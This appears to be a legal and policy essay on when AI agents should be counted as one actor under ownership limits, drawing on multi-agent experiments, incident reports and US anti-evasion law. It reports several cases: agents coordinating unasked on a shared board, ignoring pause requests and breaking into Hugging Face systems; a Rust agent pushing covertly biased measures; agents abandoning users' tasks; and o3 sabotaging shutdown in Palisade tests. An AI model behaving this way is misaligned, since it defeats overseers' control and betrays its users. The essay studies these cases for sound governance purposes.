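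Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four groups: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no resolution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

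In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The agent working in Rust was still pursuing its own assignment while it negotiated with copies of itself, and it looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

Copies of one model don't automatically combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong answer, and the facts pointing to the right one were split among them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

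Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the teams merged. That share fell as teams grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents on those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real sharing of files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. These results support the assumption that coordination gets harder as a group grows, although newer models seem to have less trouble with it.

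Shared weights gave the copies similar habits, but whether they cooperated or fought depended on the incentives their instructions created. Each seller had to maximise its own profit, but all of them did better when prices stayed high, which gave them a reason to cooperate. The programmers fought because their instructions conflicted and they could not all succeed, though the choice of model affected how the fight ended. Separate instructions and shared weights are therefore both weak evidence of whether copies act as one agent.

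An instruction that mentions no other agent can determine whether copies of a model coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running the same model half of a calculation each. In one run, the first agent could work out 34 and the second 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Each agent's instructions presented a storage space as a convenience for its own work, but the two agents shared that space and nobody told them so.

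When the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in 1 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same two figures. Even with those words, copies of Claude Sonnet 5 read each other's entries in only 2 of 50 runs, largely because they seldom wrote anything down.

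In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game to test whether one copy of a model can predict what another will do. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for a partner, who must name the animal. The players have never agreed what the light means. A right answer earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can also give up some points to reveal the animal, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", so it played well with copies of itself.

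When the researchers told other models that their partner was an identical instance, the models played worse. GPT-5.2 went from revealing the animal in about 75 percent of cases to about 5 percent. In the remaining cases, it turned on the light regardless of what it saw, which gave its partner no information.

Agents with different weights can work well together. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), newer models wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. In one layout of a cooking game, two programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 211 together, compared with 213 for a program paired with itself. Programs trained by a conventional method scored 195 with themselves but only 40 with each other. Chirra and colleagues also found that programs written by models from different developers were compatible.

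The two studies don't measure quite the same ability, because they used different games and the second let the models test and revise their programs. But if the newer result holds more widely, a difference in weights will become weaker evidence that two agents act separately.

### Separate runs that joined up unasked

In July 2026, agents in two sets of security tests began working together without being asked. OpenAI ran the larger set, in which each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a stuck agent left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could access. Others found it, and they began using the store to exchange messages. (The agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave the incident its name.) The agents pooled their work and divided up the labour, with some focusing on coordination.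 Some abandoned their own tasks to help the group.

OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the messages and the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95 percent of the agents ran an unreleased research model and 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group included two different sets of weights.

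One agent became a leading coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, an agent that wanted to replace another agent's missing file announced a countdown and went ahead when no one objected. The file's owner thanked it on returning.

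The rules often failed. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and several complained that their holds had no effect. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that they could sign their messages. Running the same model did not help them tell who had written each message.

An agent that is part of a larger actor would be expected to accept a loss that benefits the whole, and some of these agents did. They risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, sometimes under heavy pressure from agents assigned to recruit volunteers. Another agent planned a similar experiment but withdrew minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Although nearly all the agents ran the same model, some behaved like parts of one actor and others like independent actors.

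Which agents took part seems to have depended a good deal on their circumstances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and most never used the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents discovered the board and declined to join in. But OpenAI believes the model's training also mattered, and that the habit of contacting other agents grew out of training in which models worked in teams.

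The published accounts may exaggerate how organised the group was. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it may have overstated how impressive the coordination was. OpenAI also reports that agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

The British case was smaller. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge on seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, identifies the agents that coordinated across runs as instances of Mythos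 5 (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026). In UK AISI's account, the later agents were accepting an offer rather than following orders.

In each case one organisation had launched all the agents, so a limit applied to each principal would have counted them together from the start. A regulator would have a harder problem if agents belonging to a thousand different owners met on such a board, because the agents could pool their work while every owner stayed under the limit and was unaware of the others.

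### Correlation, coordination and control

Three warehouse companies might each use an instance of the same model. If all three bid for the same building on the same morning because the same advertisement appealed to them, their choices are correlated. If two of them see the third one's bid and switch to other buildings, they are coordinating. Someone who can tell all three what to buy, and can replace an agent that refuses, controls them.

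Similar behaviour can be a sign that agents are not coordinating. A well-organised team would not have given 18 branches the same name, and the agents that did coordinate on OpenAI's message board took on different jobs. An inspector who searched for companies that act identically would therefore tend to find unconnected customers of a popular model, and could easily miss a group that divides up its work.

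To show correlation, the inspector has to compare the two buyers with unrelated buyers who had the same facts. If every buyer in the region bids for an underpriced building, the inspector learns nothing from the fact that two of them did. Even if the two agree more than unrelated buyers do, the reason may only be that they use the same model.

Showing coordination requires evidence that one agent's conduct depends on another's. Abrahamsson and colleagues produced this evidence by giving each agent a storage space that really was private and changing nothing else. Both agents in pairs running GPT-6 Astra had reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in the rebuilt version. With private storage, they never both reached it. A regulator can rarely cut a channel to test whether agents depend on it, but channels sometimes fail by themselves. If two companies stop avoiding each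 other's bids in the week a shared server is down, they were probably coordinating through that server.

Contact between agents is not enough to count them as one agent. In one run of the same experiment, an agent found the number 77, which another agent with a similar problem had left in the shared space. It decided that 77 was wrong and submitted its own correct answer, 52. The study also doesn't establish that the successful agents meant to coordinate, or even realised that another agent existed.

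Control means having power over an agent, so the best evidence of it is a record of who can change the agent's instructions, shut it down or move its money. Obedience is weaker evidence. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about an action until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. The second agent had no authority over the first, whereas OpenAI could have shut down both. Routine obedience is stronger evidence than a single instance, as it is under the CFTC's policy on trading accounts. An agent that took every assignment from the board's coordinator would be an example of routine obedience.

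| Relationship | What would show it | Innocent explanation | Effect under a limit on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | More agreement than among unrelated agents with the same facts | A popular model or similar instructions | None |
| Coordination | One agent's conduct changes when another's messages or actions do | Public prices or an ordinary contract | Investigate, and add holdings together if the agents have a lasting arrangement to act as one |
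| Control | Power to instruct, stop or replace the agents, or to move their assets | A vendor's technical access | Add holdings together |

A limit on ownership should mainly be concerned with control, because a controller can put all the property to one use. Coordination is harder to classify. Two owners whose agents swap repair tips remain separate, but if the agents have settled into letting one of them choose every purchase, the owners' holdings are in practice under one direction. (How an inspector could show that agents share a goal is a separate question.)

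Shared weights can play a limited role in such a rule. If an ownership stake or management contract already links two companies and both run the same uncommon model, the rule could require the owner to prove that the companies make decisions separately, much as the futures rule requires of owners seeking an exemption. Without such a link, using the same model should lead at most to an inquiry.

Correlated behavior can cause harm even when nobody controls the agents jointly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and got 117 accepted. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could lead many instances astray at once, and recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different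 family.

A limit on what each agent owns would not prevent this, since every agent could be tiny. Lawmakers worried about it could cap the number of requests each user may send, or the share of an essential service that may depend on one model. They would be right to apply the second cap by weights, counting all copies of a model together.

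## Whether a shared goal makes agents one group

Copies of one model fought when their instructions conflicted and colluded when all of them could gain. Their goals explained their behaviour better than their weights did. Arbel and colleagues propose a general theory based on goals, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as separate where their goals diverge. By a goal they mean a result that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the agent feels anything.

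### Thin and thick identity

In this theory, thin identity means linking each action of an AI agent to a human who may have to answer for it, much as a bank must identify its customers. Thick identity means sorting the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that caused the harm.

Thin identity would be enough if people could fully control their agents. Arbel and colleagues compare agents to employees. If a Walmart employee kills several people, it may be right to hold Walmart liable, but a law that punished only Walmart would ignore the employee, who could have chosen not to kill. People who use AI agents can't check every decision either, because that would cancel out the benefit of having an agent. The law therefore also needs penalties that work on the agent, mainly by taking away property it needs for its goal.

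Such penalties fail if the law misjudges where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But suppose that both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty did, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing one twin no longer deters anybody, and the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. (Something similar has happened with real twins. A Brazilian court ordered two brothers to pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it.)

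The example of the caring twins depends on one success being enough for both, but most businesses would rather have more successes. If the ten warehouse companies all work to increase one owner's wealth, a $2 million fine on any of them costs the owner $2 million, even if a different company broke the law.

Splitting still weakens the penalty, because a court can ordinarily collect from a company only what that company holds. Suppose one company commits a fraud that earns the other nine $12 million, and a court awards the victim $20 million. The fraudulent company has only $9 million, so the group comes out $3 million ahead. A single company holding the whole $90 million would have lost $8 million.

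### Goals that mention the agent itself

Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, meaning that it is met only if the agent itself achieves it. The goal "that I run the warehouses well" is indexical, but "that the warehouses be run well" is not.

This difference is why an agent can trust some copies with property and not others. When an indexical goal is copied, "I" refers to a different agent in each copy, so ten copies have ten goals. They may still cooperate when a bargain benefits each of them, as rival companies do. But ten copies that only want the warehouses run well share one goal, which makes them well suited to splitting up to evade a size limit.

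There is a little evidence about which kind of goal current models have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. The effect was fairly small, and the prompt also told the model that it would never run again, which may have suggested a reason to resist.

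### Companies owned by people and run by AI

Officials can't read an agent's goals directly, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore want agents to sort themselves. They expect this to happen through the A-corp, their proposed company with human owners and AI managers. The owners would have to disclose their ownership.

When an A-corp starts, an AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue instances tokens with narrower powers, such as reading network settings or spending up to $100. The law would treat every action signed with the key or a token as the company's own. The company couldn't argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority, because no AI inside it would have a separate legal identity.

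Arbel and colleagues expect property ownership to group agents by goal. Every agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goal. A manager that gives full powers to an AI with a different goal may lose everything the company owns, with no legal way to recover it, so it will share full control only with agents it is confident have the same goal. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul might let one told to book a flight to Copenhagen arrange the car to the airport, but nothing else. Managers that misjudge their partners will run out of money, and their companies will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to pursue a coherent set of goals, without any official having worked out what those goals are.

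In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies of this general type, called "Automated Companies" and run entirely by AI agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, an essay for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the idea but object that the bill includes no keys, registries or disclosure of the real owners. The bill makes a company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the whole idea, arguing that legal personhood would give AI full access to financial and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would put their assets within reach of the law.

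### One agent with ten A-corps

The sorting argument explains why agents with different goals would not share control of an A-corp, but not why agents with the same goal would stay in one.

Suppose the warehouse agent holds the keys to ten A-corps with $9 million each. Every company has a single coherent goal, so none will fail through internal conflict. The agent is careful with the keys and looks after the property. Each A-corp passes Arbel and colleagues' test, but together they hold $90 million and so evade the $10 million size limit. Competition might even favour this arrangement, since an agent with only one A-corp would have to stop growing at $10 million.

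Disclosing ownership would help if one person owned all ten companies, but less if ten passive investors each owned most of one, because the agent that ties the companies together isn't an owner. The keys don't reveal that agent either, since each company has its own key and outsiders check only that a signature is valid. Arbel and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nobody has to decide whether two instances are the same agent. But a size limit based on keys would in effect count legal entities, which are cheap to create.

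Arbel and colleagues were mainly trying to assign liability, but they expect some abuse. They claim that registration costs would discourage people from registering large numbers of A-corps, and they urge courts to look past the corporate form quickly when owners manipulate it. They would also let an A-corp's manager issue tokens to other A-corps. Such a token would be useful evidence because it records that one company gave another power over its affairs, but an agent that already holds all ten keys doesn't need to issue one.

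An A-corp is therefore a reasonable unit for a lawsuit, and its signed records could help an investigator. A size limit would still need a separate rule for grouping A-corps.

### Copies as a superorganism

An agent whose goal isn't about the agent itself might accept its own deletion if that served the goal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examined this possibility for brain emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains detailed enough to do a person's work, and defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to other AI programs.

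The argument starts with the claim that superorganisms would be more productive. A company could save a worker's state when it was most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist this, but members of a superorganism would agree to it. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

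Shared values would also let copies work together without contracts or courts. Their maker could test the original's loyalties thoroughly before copying it. Experience might change a copy's values, so after a short period of work the group would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state.

Shulman also explains how an agent that cares only about its own future copies could create this kind of group. If agent A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. A therefore has a reason to remove the word "I" from its copies' instructions, even though its own goal is indexical. An inspector who found that the original warehouse agent looked after only itself would have learned little about the nine copies.

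The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. His main objection is that values drift as copies adapt to different work, and that finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. Replacing every copy with a fresh one would avoid drift but lose what the copies had learned. A single version that performs well on average across tasks may also be much worse at each task than a specialist. And agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to shared values. Copies could even agree to the terms of their deletion before they were created.

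Hanson's objections are strongest against the idea of a superorganism that takes over a whole economy. Ten warehouse companies need much less coordination, and Hanson accepts that copies of one trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. Drift is also easier to correct in today's agents than Hanson assumed. Their instructions can be stored in a separate file, so an owner could restore the original goal every night and let each agent keep its knowledge of local tenants. Some drift would remain, because an agent's memories also affect how it interprets its goal.

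Differing instructions are a more immediate problem for Shulman's argument than drift. The three copies that fought over rewriting a program had the same weights and had barely started work, so their goals hadn't had time to drift apart. A regulator can't infer a shared goal from a common origin, and evidence that two agents shared a goal last year may not show that they still do.

### Investors who act together

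US securities lawyers have decades of experience in proving that separate people act as one. In 1968, after a wave of hostile takeovers, Congress required investors who acquired a large share of a public company to disclose it. The threshold is now 5 percent, so several investors could try to avoid the rule by each buying 4 percent. To prevent this, Section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act treats people as one person, and adds their shares together, if they act as a group in acquiring, holding or disposing of a company's securities.

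One example is *Morales v. Quintel Entertainment, Inc.* (2001), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether three shareholders were a group. The three men owned a company that sold telephone consultations with psychics. In 1996 they exchanged one of its investments for shares in Quintel, a public company. One of them, Peter Stolz, received less than 2.5 percent of Quintel, but the three together had more than 18 percent. Stolz then made 40 purchases and 51 sales of Quintel shares in under two years. A shareholder sued to make him give up the profits, under a rule against quick trading by anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a company. Stolz was over that threshold only if the three men counted as a group.

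Stolz and one of the others swore that they had never agreed to acquire the shares together. The trial judge found too little evidence of an agreement and ruled for Stolz. The appeals court reversed that ruling because a jury could reasonably have inferred an agreement from what the men did:

- All three had signed the same restrictions on selling their shares.
- They put their shares into identical trusts on the same day, with the same trustee.
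- Quintel later bought back all their remaining shares on one day.

Stolz's trades did not appear coordinated with those of the others, but the court said this didn't defeat the claim, because the trades were small compared with Stolz's holding. The court did not decide whether the three were a group, and sent the case back because a jury could also have believed the sworn statements.

Several parts of the reasoning would apply to AI agents. An agreement can be informal, and circumstantial evidence can prove it. The members do not have to be trying to control the company, as long as they "combined to further a common objective" in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of its shares. A finding that a group existed also covers a particular period. Stolz argued that the group had to exist at the time of the trades, and the court accepted this for the sake of argument, then looked for evidence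 from 1996 through August 1998. Because agents' goals can change, an inspector should gather evidence from the whole period over which the limit would count their property together.

A shared adviser or a similar investment is not enough to make investors a group. In *Litzler v. CC Investments, L.D.C.* (2006), three investors had responded separately to a company's search for capital and let one lawyer negotiate for all of them. A federal trial court in New York found that they were not a group and ended the case without a trial.

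Requiring an "agreement" could cause problems with copies of an agent, because two instances with the same goal and information may divide up a market without exchanging a message. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed a similar question about investors in its *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). It took the view that concerted action can be enough to form a group without an agreement, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC adopts amendments to beneficial ownership reporting requirements*. But Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* says the SEC issued this view as guidance and did not settle the point in the wording of its rules. A 2026 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors*, still describes a group as people who "agree to act together", although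 they need neither a written agreement nor an intention to form a group. A rule for AI agents would do better to say "act together" and leave out "agree".

### Ranking the signs of a shared goal

Four observable signs can help an inspector judge whether agents act as one group. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest for applying a size limit, using the warehouse companies as an example.

| Sign | What an inspector might find | How a group could hide it |
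|---|---|---|
| One party can replace the instructions | One login that edits all ten agents' files | Ten logins that the same person uses |
| Assets move without fair payment | A $6 million building sold to another company in the group for $4 million | Fair prices on every recorded deal |
| One company accepts losses for another | Repeated refusals of profitable deals that would hurt the other nine | Staged rivalry in small deals |
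| The same people gain | One investor with 30 percent of each company | Nominees, or fees paid through a consultant |

The power to replace instructions ranks highest because whoever has it can give all the agents a new goal, and using it leaves dated records. If the same sentence appears in ten instruction files on a Monday and all ten companies stop buying in Ohio on Tuesday, the inspector has little need to investigate the agents' goals any further. A serious gap in this sign is that copies nobody can instruct any longer may still pursue a common goal. The inspector then has to rely on how the copies treat one another.

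Tax law already treats underpriced transfers as evidence of control. A company can lower its tax bill by selling goods too cheaply to a related company in a country with lower taxes, so US rules let officials correct the prices. The regulation (in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) defines control to include taxpayers "acting in concert or with a common goal or purpose". Under the same regulation, arbitrarily shifting income or deductions between companies creates a presumption of control. An inspector could likewise presume control when warehouses transfer buildings or cash to one another for too little.

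But a single free transfer may mean nothing. In one of the regulation's examples, a parent company does construction work worth $100,000 for its subsidiary and lends it a machine that would cost $25,000 to rent. The parent charges nothing for the machine but bills $125,000 for the work. The two errors cancel out, and the tax authority makes no correction if the company reports them properly. The inspector therefore has to look at all the dealings between two companies over a year.

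Fair prices do not prove independence either. According to the legal website Ezel's summary, the tax authority's *Chief Counsel Advice 201751014* (2017) found that companies without common owners were under common control because of how they were managed, but proposed no correction because the prices were fair. One agent running ten A-corps could similarly keep perfect accounts.

Accepting losses for another company is close to what Shulman meant by self-sacrifice, but it is harder to observe because the best evidence is often a deal that never happened. Suppose, for illustration, that independent companies turn down 20 percent of profitable deals that would ruin a particular neighbour, while companies in the same group as that neighbour turn down 90 percent. If a warehouse company refuses eight out of ten such deals, the refusals multiply the odds that it belongs to its neighbour's group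 by about 2,600. A starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to only 21 percent. If an unusual shared link had already raised the probability to 1 in 100, the refusals would raise it to 96 percent. This calculation assumes that each refusal is separate evidence, and ten refusals that all came from one old friendship would be much weaker evidence.

Shared profit is the easiest evidence to find that agents are one group, but also the weakest. The law on short-swing trading defines a financial interest broadly, as an opportunity to profit "directly or indirectly", and *Rubenstein v. Int'l Value Advisers, LLC* notes that an investment manager's performance fee can count. By that standard, a large pension fund has a financial interest in hundreds of companies that compete with one another. Shared profits give an owner a motive to coordinate and help an inspector decide whose messages to read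 first, but they don't show that anyone coordinated.

### Strangers with the same goal

Two charities may both want fewer children to die of malaria. Each is pleased when the other succeeds, so neither has an indexical goal, such as wanting to be the one that saves the children. If sharing a goal made them one agent, the law would have to give them a single allowance, even if their staff had never met. The signs that agents form one group can mislead here too, because charities give each other grants without payment and might well refuse a deal that would ruin the other.

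Shared training could create the same problem on a much larger scale. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude agent that examines its own motives and finds that it wants all copies of its model to help their users, be honest, reduce harm to people and improve the lives of farm animals. If 2 million businesses rented that model, their agents would share those goals from the first day. But each agent would still work for its own business, so a bakery's agent would spend the bakery's money on things the bakery needs, such as flour.

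A rule that grouped agents only by their goals could also separate agents that one person controls. The warehouse owner might tell one agent to maximise rent and another to keep every building full. These goals conflict whenever a tenant threatens to leave, so the rule would give the owner two allowances, even though the owner can rewrite both sets of instructions.

The purpose of the rule explains these results. Arbel and colleagues want penalties to deter, so they need to know which agents would respond to one. For a size limit, a shared goal is only evidence that one party controls the agents or that they have combined to use their property together. Sharing a goal does not combine the two charities, and neither board can replace the other charity's director or rewrite its agent's instructions. If their agents came to treat both bank accounts as one fund and send money to whichever clinic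 needed it most, the limit should count the accounts together, even if neither board had approved the arrangement.

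## Writing a ban on deliberate splitting

A regulator that can prove common control can add a group's holdings together without banning splitting. But if that is the only consequence, an owner has little reason not to split and hope that nobody notices. Lawmakers therefore often ban the splitting itself as well. American law has used both kinds of rule against split cash deposits since the 1980s, and that experience is a good guide to wording a ban.

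### Cash deposits below $10,000

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to report large cash transactions, mainly to help investigators look for money laundering. Three rules apply to a customer who brings in a lot of cash.

1. The bank must file a report if the customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000.
2. The bank must add together all of one person's cash deposits on the same business day, and do the same for withdrawals.
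3. The customer must not break up transactions for the purpose of evading the report. Doing so is the offence of structuring.

The daily addition applies regardless of motive. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, the two count as a single deposit of $12,000, even if the second was an afterthought. But the regulation, set out in eCFR's *Aggregation*, applies only if the bank knows that both deposits are by or on behalf of the same person. Under a parallel rule for casinos, in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a casino is deemed to know what any employee learns on the job, including by examining its books and logs.

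The addition also covers only one day, so a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday never triggers a report. Several federal appeals courts once held that this was not a crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring*, those decisions made it difficult to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way, so Congress created the structuring offence in 1986. The offence carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

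### Ratzlaf's casino debt

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, which gave him a week to pay, according to Pomeroy-Murphy's case summary, *Ratzlaf v. United States*. When he came back with $100,000 in cash, a casino employee told him that casinos and banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

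He clearly meant to avoid the reports, but the law then punished only people who broke it "willfully". In January 1994 a sharply divided U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew structuring was unlawful. Investigators in other cases had generally not collected such evidence, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began asking courts to overturn their convictions.

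Congress removed the word "willfully" in September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and meant to evade the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime.

A ban on splitting should also state exactly what the owner must have known. If the warehouse owner knows about the $10 million limit and registers nine more companies to stay under it, it shouldn't matter whether the owner believed this was a legal loophole. The Justice Department's manual also describes a 1993 appeals court decision that would have accepted "reckless disregard" of a legal duty instead of knowledge. That standard could be useful against a principal who suspects what an agent is doing and decides not to check.

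### Seizures of lawful money

The offence was easier to prove without the word "willfully". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize money on probable cause that someone had structured it. To keep the money, the government only had to show that the structuring was more likely than not to have happened.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined a random sample of seizure cases from 2012 to 2014 in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). TIGTA could determine where the money came from in 278 of them, and in 252 of those (91 percent) it found no illegal source and no other illegal activity connected with the structuring. Most of the owners in these cases ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and gas stations. The IRS identified tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases.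 In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Investigators usually got a warrant based on the pattern of transactions and interviewed the owner after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners contested the seizure until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had filed its case too late.

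A person can be guilty of structuring lawful money, so the audit doesn't show that these owners were innocent. The IRS's head of criminal investigation made the same point in the agency's reply, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, and said the programme had never broken the law. The IRS had already stopped seizing lawful money for structuring alone in October 2014, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in the fiscal year that ended just before the change to 22 in the next.

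In 2017, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to write such a limit into law (Money Laundering News, 2017), and Congress enacted the limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The reform did not change the offence of structuring.

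Only part of this criticism applies to a size limit. The cash report is meant to help find other crimes, so a restaurant owner who evades it with legally earned money does little harm, but ten jointly run warehouse companies defeat a size limit even if all their money is legally earned. The criticism of the IRS's procedure does apply. Many independent companies will hold $9 million under a $10 million limit, and a regulator that froze their assets because of that figure and investigated only afterwards would make the same mistake as the IRS, with equally serious results.

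### Clauses from competition law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on very large online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it passes several thresholds, including 45 million monthly users for one of its services. Article 13 says a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around those thresholds. For example, a company with 60 million users couldn't avoid the duties by relaunching its service as two apps with 30 million each.

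Under Article 13, the European Commission can also designate the company as a gatekeeper despite any such practice. If it merely suspects splitting, it can demand any information it considers necessary to find out. A regulator of AI agents would need a similar power, especially to get instruction files and logs, because only the owner or vendor is likely to have them.

The American merger rules have a broader clause, Rule 801.90, which requires officials to disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notifying a merger, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. In an example from the rule's text (FTC, 2010), the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold for notification, but officials would treat the five as one sale.

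FTC staff test for the forbidden purpose by asking whether the companies would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file for merger review. Toshiba and Canon failed this test in a 2016 sale. Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended, and the review would have taken too long. It sold the voting shares to a new shell company for $900, and sold options and a nonvoting share to Canon for about $6 billion. According to the FTC, the shell company had no stake in how well the business did, because it would later hand the business to Canon for a fixed fee. Toshiba and Canon each paid $2.5 million to settle.

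Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy was no defence, because it got the money in time only by skipping the wait. The FTC doesn't count a structure as a device if a company chooses it for an unrelated tax benefit and it happens to avoid a filing. A buyer that really stays below the threshold also commits no violation, even if it does so to avoid review. The heirs who each take one warehouse company and run it independently would be safe for the same reason.

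A clause based on purpose can also reach groups that fall outside the ownership tests. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes the British construction company Beazer's 1987 purchase of shares in Koppers, an American company. Beazer bought $14.8 million of the shares itself, just below the $15 million notification threshold at the time, and more through a new partnership with two financial institutions. No partner held half of the partnership, so it had no ultimate parent and did not have to notify. The agencies treated the partnership as a way to avoid notifying, and Beazer paid $760,000. Two LLCs that own each other also have no ultimate parent, so a similar clause could reach them if someone set them up to evade a limit.

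The rule's breadth makes its reach uncertain. The law firm HSF Kramer calls enforcement sporadic and the boundary "necessarily imprecise". In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of a rival, Groq, and hired many of its key employees. Neither step required a merger filing. In March 2026 two senators suggested that the deal might be a device for avoiding the filing requirement. HSF Kramer argues that it wasn't, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others.

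### When no person meant the agent to split

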